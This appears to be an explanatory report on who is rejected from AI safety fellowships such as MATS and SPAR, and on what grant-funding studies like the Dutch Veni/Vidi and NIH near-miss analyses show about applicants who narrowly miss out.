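# Rejected AI safety applicants: near-misses, feedback and applying again

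## Who is turned away from AI safety programs, and what counts as a near-miss

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under someone who already works in it. Part-time projects and short courses prepare people for these fellowships. The best-known programs reject more than nine in ten applicants. Some of those rejected were never likely to do the work well. Others would have got in with a different mentor or in a round with a few more places, and what happens to them affects how many capable people the field has.

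### The programs and how they choose

MATS (formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs for ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley and London. It is divided into streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship with its own researchers as mentors. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosts the six-month Astra Fellowship, and the Pivotal fellowship in London lasts nine weeks. SPAR is part-time and remote, typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week, and does not require earlier research experience. Beginners can take courses or attend bootcamps. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course meets online in groups of about eight, over six days or six weeks. ML4Good runs camps for about 20 people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

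Applicants to the fellowships go through several stages. For the Winter 2027 MATS cohort, they first filled in a form with written answers, named two references and took a 20-minute reasoning test. On the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, those who advanced took one or two standard tests, including three to five hours of coding, and then applied to particular streams. Mentors read those applications, often set their own work tests and interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants ranked the streams, and a matching process turned both sets of rankings into offers. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists similar stages, starting with a first screening, followed by a coding test with a check of referrals, work tests and an interview. Pivotal's shortlisted candidates do a video interview, a task from the mentor and a personal interview.

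In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on one MATS application that did not lead to an offer. The general form took four hours, questions from individual streams took thirteen, a coding test took two and a work test took three.

MATS's application pages don't give the number of applicants. The fullest figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the program's recent rounds. It looks like internal work by MATS, but it is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, so its numbers deserve some caution. They are consistent with MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest round up to then. The MATS row below comes from one of its analyses, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the SPAR row comes from Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR. The other rows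 come from the programs' calls for applications.

| Program | Round | Applicants | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| SPAR | Autumn 2026 | 6,000 applications | well over 500 expected | 8% or more |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | none given | about 25 | typically around 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows | All since early 2025 | none given | more than 200 | none given |
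| Astra | From September 2026 | none given | none given | none given |

Kairos does not specify whether the 6,000 are people or applications to single projects. If they are project applications, the share of people who get in could be a good deal higher than 8%, because many people apply to several projects. In autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got a place, and 33% of those who applied to six or more. (People who send more applications may also be keener or better prepared, so the extra applications need not account for the whole difference.)

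Competition has grown quickly. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos reports that the number of strong applicants also rose, though more slowly. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another MATS analysis, counts 878 completed applications three rounds before Summer 2026, which had 2,210. Figures in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from MATS's side, show that the MATS acceptance rate fell from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025. The Summer 2026 rate of 5.7% suggests that the fall has paused, if the two rates count applicants in the same way.

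### Why a field short of talent rejects capable people

Organisations in the field say they cannot find the people they need, while programs reject thousands of applicants. This is largely because the shortage is of senior people. In the last quarter of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that the scarcest people were those able to supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation with money and many good applications may therefore have nobody to train a new hire, so it hires only people who can work almost alone from the start.

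A CV is poor evidence of that. The interviewees put most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in the word of a colleague who had worked with them. Fellowships produce this kind of evidence, so a rejected applicant probably loses the chance of a reference that employers would believe, as well as the summer. The interviewees expected the bar to rise further. They thought AI tools would reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers notice when generated code is badly designed and juniors often accept it.

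MATS presents these findings as impressions from interviews. It picked the organisations itself and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that employers rely on fellowships.

A shortage of mentors cannot fully explain the rejections either. MATS accepted every would-be mentor for Summer 2022 but only 27% for Winter 2026, according to the same comment that reports its acceptance rates. More people are willing to mentor there than MATS accepts, either because it judges the rest unsuitable or because it lacks room for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, adds that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, but its author had not yet published the research behind that claim. If the claim is true, some programs leave places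 empty because they doubt the remaining applicants.

For three past cohorts, *MATS fellow selection* tested how well applications predicted the ratings fellows later got from their mentors. Applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the later ratings. These figures make the selection look somewhat worse than it is, because only people who got in have ratings, and if nearly all of them did well on a test, their scores differ too little to predict much. Even so, a process this noisy must reject a fair number of people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

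Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's greatest need had become generalists, the people who run programs and organisations, while most fellowships still select for research. Someone who could meet that need may fail a research test and hear nothing about generalist roles.

### Five kinds of rejected applicant

People who get no offer fall roughly into five groups.

- Near-misses would have done well, and the program ran out of room. A mentor with two places ranks three people she would gladly supervise, and the third gets nothing.
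- Some applicants need more training first. A software engineer who has never trained a neural network might be a strong candidate in a year, after working through ARENA (a machine-learning curriculum for AI safety) and replicating a paper or two, which is what SPAR recommends.
- Some have picked the wrong stream. A lawyer who applies to a project on the inner workings of neural networks may be the very person a governance mentor is looking for. A senior researcher who applies to a beginners' course has made the same kind of mistake.
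- Long-shots lack the skills and seem unlikely to gain them. Someone who has tried for years to learn programming without success has poor prospects on a coding-heavy track.
- Visas, location or timing block the rest. MATS sometimes lets an exceptionally strong candidate take part for 20 hours a week, but MATS's *Autumn 2026* rules exclude this for anyone who needs a J-1 visa to come to the United States, and the London office offers no visa support. A parent in Brazil who can spare only half the week would have to find a mentor willing to work remotely.

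Whether a rejected applicant counts as a near-miss depends on the program as well as the person. An engineer who needs more training before MATS may be ready for SPAR now.

No program publishes the sizes of these groups, but the MATS figures for Summer 2026 allow a rough estimate of one of them. Of the 2,077 people who got no offer, 212 failed a first screen for minimum standards. Another 1,187 were rejected at the next stage, where a language model had graded their materials, and 615 reached the mentors but weren't on any stream's ranked list. The split between the 1,187 and the 615 is uncertain, because different pages of the analysis put the number who reached mentors at about 600, 804 and 1,059. The remaining 63 were on a stream's ranked list and ended up on the waiting list. They are about 3% of everyone without an offer, and the only ones the selection process marked as close.

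### Comparing people on either side of the line

Comparing everyone who got into a program with everyone who was rejected doesn't show what rejection does to someone. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places and a panel ranks them from 1 to 100. Five years later, 14 of the 20 accepted applicants (70%) work in AI safety, as do 16 of the 80 rejected applicants (20%). But the panel chose the people who looked stronger and more committed, and many of them would have ended up in the field anyway.

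If a program has 20 places, the applicant ranked 20th is a narrow win and the one ranked 21st is a near-miss. They are so close that one reviewer's mood could have reversed their order. If the later careers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff differ on average, the decision is the likely cause. Statisticians call this cutoff comparison regression discontinuity.

One pair proves nothing, so researchers pool many rounds. Say that over fifty rounds 30 of the people ranked 20th stay in the field and 24 of those ranked 21st. The estimated effect of a place is then 12 percentage points, where the crude comparison gave 50. With fifty people on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of 12 points, and researchers therefore widen the band, perhaps to ranks 16 to 25. A wider band brings in people who are less alike. The usual remedy is to fit a trend on each side of the line and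 measure the jump where the two trends meet it:

$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

Here $s$ is an applicant's score, $c$ is the cutoff score, $Y$ is the later outcome, and $\tau$ is the effect of getting in for an applicant exactly at the cutoff.

The method assumes that nothing except the decision changes abruptly at the cutoff. If staff at a program with 20 places quietly move a favourite from 21st to 20th, the narrow winners include someone with an extra advantage, and researchers can mistake the effect of that advantage for an effect of the program. Waiting lists cause a milder problem, because a near-miss becomes a winner when number 20 declines and number 21 takes the place. Researchers have to correct for how often this happens.

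Even a clean result applies only to applicants near the cutoff. It cannot show how rejection would have affected the applicant ranked first, or whether a place would have helped the one ranked 90th.

### Where no single ranking exists

Research funders often score all proposals on one scale, so the best evidence on near-misses comes from grants. AI safety programs rarely have such a scale.

At SPAR, each mentor selects applicants separately. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. The runner-up for the most popular project may have been a better researcher than anyone who applied to the least popular one, and could still have ended the round without a place. Programs can also reach different decisions about the same person. One applicant, who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, applied to every open fellowship,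 was rejected by several, got into MATS and gave the first spotlight talk at its symposium.

MATS comes closer to a single ranking, at least halfway through its process. For the empirical track in Summer 2026, it gave each applicant a central score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills, and used it to decide who would go on to the mentors. There was no sharp cutoff in practice. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* sorts the track's 1,683 applicants into fifths by score. Nearly everyone in the top fifth reached the mentors, but so did 58% of the next fifth and 16% of the bottom fifth. Applicants could also reach the mentors through another track or a few special routes.

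The mentors then agreed with the score only in part. Among applicants who reached the mentors, one ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than one ranked by none about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Streams also valued different skills. Those working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems valued software engineering and soft skills.

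*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 people trained by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda all failed the central stage, with scores clearly too low to call borderline. Streams nevertheless ranked eight of them (57%), perhaps through Nanda's own separate selection process, compared with 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Fourteen people are too few to show that the score was wrong about them, but whether they count as near-misses depends on whether one uses the score or the rankings.

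A person is a near-miss only relative to a particular cutoff, for one stream at one stage of one round. At MATS, the clearest cases are the 63 people on the waiting list, whom at least one stream wanted. Someone who fell just short on the central score is a near-miss in a much weaker sense. MATS sent roughly the top 600 scorers forward, which puts the cutoff inside the second-highest fifth, and streams ranked only about 8% of the people in that fifth. Comparing applicants just above and below that cutoff could tell us little about the effect of getting a place, because hardly anyone in either group got one.

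Each mentor's list of applicants has its own cutoff for admission. With 120 fellows for 100 mentors, most lists have only one or two people just above the cutoff and as many just below. A proper comparison of AI safety applicants on either side of the cutoff would have to pool lists from many streams and several rounds, then find out where those applicants went afterwards.

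## Whether people who narrowly lose a grant keep applying

Research funders often have a single ranked list of applicants, which AI safety programs lack. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) has run a personal research grant scheme since 2000. In each competition, a committee ranks the applicants, and NWO funds them from the top until the money runs out. Researchers can therefore look up what happened years later to people who finished one or two places above or below the funding cutoff.

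The scheme's grants for different career stages include the Veni, worth up to €250,000, for people who finished a PhD within the last three years, and the Vidi, worth up to €800,000, for people within eight years of the PhD. The committee rejects more than half of all applications at first reading, without scoring them. Outside referees review the rest, the applicants respond to the referees' criticisms, and the committee interviews the best candidates before deciding the final ranking. Someone who narrowly misses a Veni has therefore got further than most applicants, as had the 63 people on the MATS waiting list.

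### What happened to the Dutch near-misses

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two Veni applicants just below the funding line in each competition with the two just above it. Of the near-misses, 40% later applied for a Vidi and 10% won one, compared with 59% and 26% of the narrow winners. The 19-percentage-point difference in application rates is the participation gap.

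There is good reason to think the decision itself caused these differences. People ranked third or fourth above the line were not significantly more likely to apply for a Vidi, or to win one, than people ranked first or second above it. A similar gap in rank made no significant difference among the unfunded applicants either. The narrow winners also had no better records than the narrow losers when they applied, since publications and citations rose gradually with rank and did not jump at the line.

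The funding gap grew for years. Bol and colleagues added up what each person won in four later competitions, two at NWO and two at the European Research Council. After four years narrow winners were about €40,000 ahead of near-misses on average, and after eight years about €180,000 ahead. By then they had won more than twice as much in total. These sums exclude the Veni grant itself. Near-misses won less often, but when they did win, they won as much as anyone else.

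The grant also seems to have affected who became a professor. In 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competitions, 19% of near-misses and 28% of narrow winners held full professorships. This result is statistically weaker than the one on applications, but the difference is large for applicants ranked only one or two places apart.

Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, after a 1968 article by Robert Merton. It means that early success raises the chance of later success, even between people of equal ability. The usual explanation is that success brings resources, which lead to better work and so to more grants. The Dutch figures don't fit this explanation well, because narrow winners published no more than near-misses after the grant and were cited no more often. Bol and colleagues think reviewers may instead have given credit for the earlier award. They also allow that the grant may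 have given winners time to write better proposals. Both explanations concern how submitted applications fare, but many near-misses never submitted another.

### How much of the gap comes from not applying

Freek Ruesink and Marielle Non, of the Dutch government's economic policy bureau (CPB), reanalysed the same data. In *Geen bewijs voor selectiebias bij Vidi-toekenning na correctie voor zelfselectie* ("No evidence of selection bias in Vidi awards after correction for self-selection", 2019), they argue that the Matthew effect in Vidi grants arises mainly, and perhaps only, because people choose not to apply. If so, a funder worried about near-misses should try to get more of them to apply, and has less reason to change how it reviews.

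They published the counts for each rank. The table below groups these in pairs. Positive ranks won a Veni and negative ranks did not.

| Rank for the Veni | People | Applied for a Vidi | Won a Vidi | Won, as a share of everyone | Won, as a share of those who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and +6 | 186 | 128 (69%) | 50 | 27% | 39% |
| +3 and +4 | 239 | 147 (62%) | 53 | 22% | 36% |
| +1 and +2 | 241 | 143 (59%) | 61 | 25% | 43% |
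| −1 and −2 | 249 | 99 (40%) | 25 | 10% | 25% |
| −3 and −4 | 203 | 79 (39%) | 22 | 11% | 28% |
| −5 and −6 | 137 | 43 (31%) | 17 | 12% | 40% |

(By these counts 25% of narrow winners won a Vidi, a point below the figure that Bol and colleagues give.)

The share of a group that wins a Vidi is the share that applies, multiplied by the success rate of those who apply:

$$\text{near-misses: } \frac{99}{249} \times \frac{25}{99} = 0.398 \times 0.253 = 0.10$$

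$$\text{narrow winners: } \frac{143}{241} \times \frac{61}{143} = 0.593 \times 0.427 = 0.25$$

Near-misses did worse on both factors. Suppose they had applied as often as narrow winners did, and succeeded as often as the near-misses who really applied. Then 148 of the 249 would have applied, instead of 99, and about 37 would have won, instead of 25:

$$0.593 \times 0.253 = 0.15$$

That takes the near-misses from 10% to 15%, which closes about a third of the gap.

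Equalising the success rates first changes the answer. If near-misses had applied at their own low rate but succeeded as often as narrow winners, they would have won 17% of the time (0.398 × 0.427). The remaining difference, from 17% to 25%, is due to participation and makes up just over half of the gap. Participation accounts for more in this order because each extra application has a better chance of winning. Neither order is more correct, so not applying accounts for somewhere between a third and a little over half of the gap.

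The 15% figure still depends on the assumption that near-misses who didn't apply again would have done as well as those who did. If they didn't reapply because their work had gone badly, the figure is too high.

### Why the success rates are hard to read

By this arithmetic, participation explains a large part of the difference, but clearly not all of it. Ruesink and Non would not accept the arithmetic as a measure of how reviewers behave, because of the bottom row of the table. People who had finished five or six places below the line won 17 of the 43 times they applied, or 40%. That is almost as high as the narrow winners' 43% and well above the 25% for people who had most narrowly missed a Veni. It would be very odd for a committee to hold a lost Veni against people who just missed but not against people who missed by more. So, they argue, we can't use the last column to determine whether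 committees favour earlier winners.

The people in that column chose to apply, which can make the comparison misleading. Suppose ten people finished well below the line, and only the four who have since published something impressive apply for a Vidi. Two win, a success rate of 50%. Ten narrow winners all apply, whatever they have published since, and three win, a success rate of 30%. The rejected group now looks stronger, although it won fewer grants and may have been no better to begin with. Statisticians call this kind of false difference collider bias. A cutoff comparison works because the people on either side of the line are alike, but those who choose to apply for the next grant may not be.

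Still, the objection doesn't show that participation is "perhaps the only cause". If rejection makes people pickier about when to apply, the near-misses who applied were a more select group than the narrow winners who did, and their 25% success rate is inflated. Correcting for that would widen the difference in success rates. For participation to explain everything, the best near-misses would have to stay out while the weaker ones applied. That could happen if the best ones found good positions that made a Vidi unnecessary, but Ruesink and Non offer no evidence of this.

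A result of 17 out of 43 is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 54%, so luck may explain much of the strange bottom row. The difference between 25 wins in 99 applications and 61 in 143 is larger than luck usually produces. I read the table as suggesting that near-misses lost a lot by not applying, and probably lost something at the review stage too, whether because reviewers respected the earlier award or because winners sent in better proposals.

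*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication with data from six funders, also found a Matthew effect, which its authors attribute mostly to who applies.

### Staying out of a competition and leaving research

Someone who skips the Vidi competition may still be in research, with a university post, a place on a colleague's grant or money from another funder. Attrition, which means leaving the field or the funding system for good, is a separate question.

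Bol and colleagues checked whether near-misses applied less because more of them had left academia or moved abroad. They report that neither explains the gap, and that it arose because near-misses chose not to apply.

An earlier study complicates this. *Up or out?* (Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel, 2013) also compared applicants on either side of the cutoff in the Dutch scheme, using tax and university staff records. Six years after applying, winners were six percentage points more likely than similar rejected applicants to work in academia, seven points more likely to be full professors and five points more likely to have won a further grant.

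The two findings can be reconciled. Gerritsen and colleagues pooled all three of the scheme's grants, including the one for senior researchers, so their six points are not an estimate for Veni applicants alone. But even if the figure does hold for Veni applicants, and everyone who left academia would otherwise have applied for a Vidi, leaving would account for only six points of the 19-point participation gap. The other 13 would come from people who stayed in academia and did not apply.

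### Awards that pay for training

A Veni pays a trained researcher to run a project. In science, the awards most like an AI safety fellowship are those that pay for training in the first years after a PhD or medical degree. Two studies of these awards compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. One covers a Dutch grant for work abroad, and the other covers American postdoctoral fellowships, though other researchers dispute the American study's method. The remaining studies use weaker methods to compare winners with losers.

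The Dutch Rubicon grant pays for up to two years at a foreign institution, and people must apply within a year of finishing the PhD. *Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) followed applicants from 2005 to 2013 and counted people as having left academia if they stopped publishing within five years. Among those within four ranks of the funding cutoff, 14% of rejected applicants stopped publishing, compared with 6% of winners.

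The winners ranked higher and had slightly better records to start with, so the grant may not explain all of that sizeable difference. When the researchers fitted a trend on each side of the funding cutoff and measured the jump there, the difference shrank to 5.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for gender, discipline and earlier publications reduced it to 0.8 points. The researchers conclude that the grant had no significant effect on leaving academia, and suggest that rejected applicants found other ways to start a career.

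The lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that there was no effect. The margin of error on the 5.7 points runs from about 14 points fewer winners leaving to about 3 points more, a range that includes an effect as large as the one Gerritsen and colleagues found. When Non and colleagues widened the comparison to six ranks on each side, the effect on stopping was 6.5 points and significant, though it narrowly missed significance after the same adjustments. They found no effect in either range on whether someone published anything after 2017. The study also can't show whether rejection puts people off trying again, because NWO lets people apply for a Rubicon only once.

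The American award, the F32, is more like a research fellowship in AI safety. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives it to recent graduates to do research in a mentor's laboratory. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used a cutoff comparison on applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that the fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

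Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that nobody should use a cutoff comparison for this award, because NIH staff have so much discretion that there is no real cutoff. Reviewers score the applications, but staff then consider their own institute's research priorities and the quality of the training on offer. From 1996 to 2008, about one decision in eight went against the order of the scores.

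They matched winners with rejected applicants who had similar scores and, in the fuller versions, similar backgrounds and the same NIH institute. In the full sample, winning raised the chance that someone later applied for an NIH research grant by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what they matched on, and the chance of winning one by 4 to 6 points. Here too, early losers stayed out more often, though the difference is about half the size of the Dutch one.

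Matching has its own weakness because it makes two groups alike only in what the records contain, and the staff's discretion makes this worse. If staff favoured applicants who seemed more committed to research, some of the 7 to 10 point difference existed before any awards were made. Heggeness and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, since the applicants were a fairly uniform group whose mentors had encouraged them to apply.

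The most encouraging figures for rejected applicants come from Harvard's KL2/CMeRIT program, but they are also among the hardest to interpret. The program gives early-career medical researchers two years of funding, mentoring and courses. In *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, Bredella, McGroarty and colleagues (2022) traced 109 awardees and 378 rejected applicants. In 2020, 92% of the awardees and 75% of the rejected applicants were still doing clinical or translational research (research that turns laboratory findings into treatments). Of the rejected applicants still in research, 58% had gone on to win NIH funding, compared with 72% of awardees.

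The researchers write that they were "surprised and happy" at how many rejected applicants had carried on. But they made only a crude comparison of everyone who got in with everyone who didn't, with no cutoff and no matching. The evidence for a gap in NIH funding is also weaker without the first cohort, in 2008, which had no open application process and so no rejected applicants. Excluding that cohort, the figures are 70% and 58%, a difference that chance could explain.

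The 58% leaves out everyone who had quit research, and rejected applicants were more likely to have quit. If the overall rates of staying in research also hold for the years in the funding analysis, and nobody who quit had won NIH funding, then about 44% of all rejected applicants won NIH funding (0.75 × 0.58), against about 66% of awardees (0.92 × 0.72). That widens the gap from 14 points to more than 20. Similarly, a fellowship that reports only on the rejected applicants it can still find in the field will make rejection look less harmful than it was.

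The newest study, Stavropoulou and Viney's *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), covers 408 winners and 451 losers of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council. All of them applied between 2006 and 2016 and reached the final board. The council's scores were too incomplete to compare applicants just above and below the cutoff, so Stavropoulou and Viney weighted the losers to resemble the winners in age, sex, earlier publications, earlier funding and several other respects. Winners brought in more research money afterwards. Overall, they weren't published or cited more than losers, although women who won were cited more than women who lost.

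Part of the difference in money comes from how the researchers built the sample. They removed 45 people who lost at the council but won an early-career award from another funder. These people were 10% of the losers at the final stage, and presumably some of the most successful. Removing them makes sense for measuring the effect of an award compared with having none, but it makes the results a poor guide to what happens after a rejection, because finding another funder is one of the main possible outcomes.

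None of these studies counted how many people tried again for the same award. *Predoctoral grant writing among physician-scientist trainees* offers some evidence from a survey of American trainees who are qualifying as both doctors and scientists. Of the 76 who had applied for an NIH training fellowship without winning one, 60 (79%) had resubmitted or planned to. Only 40% of Dutch near-misses applied for a Vidi, but revising last year's proposal takes less work than competing for a bigger grant years later. The survey figure may also be too high, because some of the 60 had only planned to resubmit and people who gave up on grants may be less likely to answer a survey about them.

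AI safety applicants can also try again soon, because MATS and SPAR recruit more than once a year. That might keep more of them applying than the Vidi figures suggest. But the Dutch applicants who narrowly missed a grant already had PhDs and often research jobs, while many AI safety applicants would have to pay for further preparation themselves.

### Why near-misses stop

Bol and colleagues name discouragement and a lack of resources as possible explanations, but they have no data on how applicants felt. NWO's committees don't tell applicants their rank, so someone who missed by one place got the same answer as someone who missed by six. Among applicants below the funding line, the share who later applied for a Vidi changed little with rank, from 40% to 39% to 31%, and neighbouring groups did not differ significantly. Among those just above the line, it was 59%. People seem to have responded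 to the decision itself and hardly at all to how close they had come. Either discouragement or missing out on the money would produce that pattern.

Near-misses may also have underestimated their chances, as Ruesink and Non suggest. Those who did apply for a Vidi won a quarter of the time, compared with a success rate of about 14% across the whole scheme in 2017. A near-miss who stayed out because applying seemed pointless was therefore probably wrong, unless they knew something about their own work that the ranking didn't capture. One reviewer of the six-funder replication suggests, based on anecdote, that researchers make this mistake because they tend to take one rejection as the verdict of the whole agency, when different people will probably read their work next time.

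None of these studies asked near-misses what they thought their chances were, so the idea that they underrate themselves remains a guess. The nearest evidence is a survey, *Early-career researchers in Chile*, in which 60.7% of people who had never applied for the country's regular research grant gave an insufficient CV as the main reason. Many of them may have been right, and the question wasn't limited to people a funder had turned down before. Still, the survey does show that people often rule themselves out before a committee can. To find out whether near-misses underrate themselves, a funder would have to ask them to estimate their chances soon after the rejection, then compare those estimates with how similar people did when they applied. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell near-misses how close they came, which would help most if near-misses do underrate themselves.

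A Veni frees its holder from some teaching, so a near-miss with a full teaching load has fewer free weeks to write a Vidi proposal. If winners had much more time for research, one might expect them to publish more, but they did not. They could have spent the extra time on proposals instead, but no one has recorded how many hours either group spent teaching or writing.

Gerritsen and colleagues found that six years on, winners were ten percentage points *less* likely than losers to have a permanent contract, which fits this explanation but also suggests another. The researchers suspect that losers looked for a secure job straight away, while winners could put it off, and that some losers may have accepted more teaching in return. More teaching would leave them less time to apply for a Vidi. With a permanent contract, they may also have less need of one, in which case not applying was a reasonable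 choice rather than a sign of discouragement. The contract records don't include teaching loads, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

Losing a grant matters less if the applicant can get money from another funder. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren suggest that NIH grants have a small effect on output partly because researchers who lose one may move to another source. Evidence from one such source, the National Science Foundation, doesn't support this. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found no significant difference between NIH near-misses and narrow winners in the foundation's funding over the next ten years. If near-misses did replace the money, they got it from universities, charities or companies, whose grants none of these studies tracked in full.

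## Whether those who persist after a near-miss do better work

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang compared young American medical researchers just above and just below a funding cutoff. The near-misses who kept going published as many papers as the narrow winners, and other scientists cited those papers more often, even though near-misses apply for fewer grants afterwards and win less money.

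This finding is called the early-career setback effect. If rejection itself makes people better researchers, someone who narrowly missed out has a good reason to carry on. But the people who carry on may be those whose work was going well anyway. Vincent Traag and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from six other funders and think this second explanation is likelier.

### What happened to the NIH near-misses

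The R01 is the NIH's main research grant and pays $1.3 million over five years on average. About half of all applications fail before the review panel discusses or scores them. Panel members score the rest from 100 (best) to 500 (worst), and NIH decides which to fund mostly by score. Wang, Jones and Wang studied applications from 1990 to 2005 by people who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years. The funding cutoff varies between panels and years, so they worked out each panel's cutoff from the scores that had won funding, and kept only applicants within five points of it. That left 623 near-misses and 561 narrow winners. When they applied, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven characteristics, including earlier publications, earlier citations and the standing of their institutions.

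Near-misses were more likely than narrow winners to leave the NIH system. The share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower a year after the decision and 11.8 points lower after seven years. In a regression, one near-miss increased attrition by an estimated 12.6 points over ten years. People who left the NIH system had not necessarily left research.

The rest of the comparison covers those who stayed. A hit paper is one among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

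| Outcome | Near-misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that became hits, years 1–5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Citations per paper, years 1–5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Citations per paper, years 6–10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Papers reporting a clinical trial, years 1–10 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Papers that a clinical trial later cited, years 1–10 | 34% | 28.4% |

Both groups had a hit rate far above the 5% expected of average scientists. The near-misses' median paper also had more citations, so a few famous papers don't explain the gap between the groups. The gap remained when the researchers defined a hit as the top 1%, 10% or 15% of papers.

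The near-misses did this with less money. Over the first five years they received $290,000 less per person from NIH than the narrow winners did, and no more from other funders. In the second five years the difference in NIH funding disappeared.

### How large the advantage is

The raw gap in hit papers is 2.8 points. To estimate how much of the difference rejection caused, Wang, Jones and Wang used a version of the cutoff comparison that allows for a few exceptions, since NIH funds some applications below the cutoff and passes over some above it. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

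$$\text{effect of a near-miss} = \frac{\text{difference in hit rate across the cutoff}}{\text{difference in chance of rejection across the cutoff}}$$

Suppose 16% of papers by applicants just below the cutoff become hits, compared with 13% for those just above it. If everyone below the cutoff was rejected and everyone above it was accepted, rejection raises the hit rate by 3 percentage points. If scoring below the cutoff raises the chance of rejection by only 50 percentage points, half as many rejections produce the same gap, so the effect of rejection is 6 points.

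According to the published estimate, a near-miss increased the probability of publishing a hit paper over the next ten years by 6.1%, and citations per paper by 9.67, or 34%. The 6.1% makes more sense as percentage points added to the chance that any one paper becomes a hit, which would take a researcher from about 13 hits in a hundred papers to about 19. Northwestern University's press release, *Science proves that what doesn’t kill you makes you stronger* (2019), described near-misses as "6.1% more likely to publish a hit paper". That wording suggests a small relative increase in a scientist's chance of ever having a hit, but the near-misses' raw hit rate was already 21% higher than the narrow winners' in relative terms.

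The evidence for an effect of this size is fairly thin. If every paper counts as a separate observation, the probability of a raw gap this large arising by chance, with no real difference, is less than one in a thousand. But papers by the same person tend to resemble each other, so treating thousands of papers by a few hundred people as independent overstates the evidence. The regression allows for this, and its p-value for hit papers is 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. That implies a plausible range for the effect from barely above zero to about 12 points. In a supplement to *Early-career setback and future career impact*, the researchers also counted hit papers per person. Near-misses had about two more than narrow winners over ten years, a 19% advantage, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107).

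The researchers may also have credited some papers to the wrong applicants. They matched papers to applicants with a program, which they checked against Google Scholar profiles. It found 71% of people's papers, and 85% of its matches were correct. The program identified people partly through papers that NIH had funded, and narrow winners presumably had more of those, so it may have made different mistakes for the two groups. This is a minor worry, because other ways of matching the papers gave the same overall result.

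### Whether the weaker near-misses had simply left

If rejection drives out the weakest researchers, the average quality of those who remain goes up even if nobody improves. Wang, Jones and Wang checked for this using researchers' records from before the decision. Among both near-misses and narrow winners, those who left had weaker records than those who stayed. The near-misses who stayed had similar earlier records to the winners who stayed.

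Their main test, which they call "conservative removal", adjusts for the higher share of narrow winners who stayed. They removed enough winners to make that share equal in both groups, starting with those who went on to publish many papers but hardly any hits. This deliberately favors the winners, because it assumes the extra people who stayed were the least successful of them. The near-misses still did better, with odds of a hit about 17% higher per paper. Without the removal, their odds were 25% higher in the first five years and 19% higher in the next five.

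Winning might also have caused the gap by making people's work worse, for instance by tying them to the project they had proposed. To test this, the researchers compared the near-misses with clear winners, whose scores were 10 to 20 points better than the cutoff. In the three years before the decision, the clear winners had published 2.3 hit papers each, compared with 1.7 for near-misses, and their papers had 13% more citations. Over the ten years afterwards, the two groups did about equally well once the researchers had applied the same removal procedure. A decline among narrow winners could not explain why the near-misses caught up with the clear winners. However, this comparison again includes only the near-misses who stayed, so the result depends on the removal procedure having worked.

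### What the near-misses might have done differently

Wang, Jones and Wang tested four changes people might have made after rejection that could explain any improvement in their work, but confirmed none of them.

The researchers first checked whether near-misses had turned to more original research, measured by how unusual a combination of earlier work each paper drew on, and found no significant difference. Near-misses didn't work in larger teams or with more eminent colleagues either. Their advantage remained in papers on which they were first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who did or led the work. Near-misses were also no more likely than winners to move to another institution (40% did, against 42% of winners).

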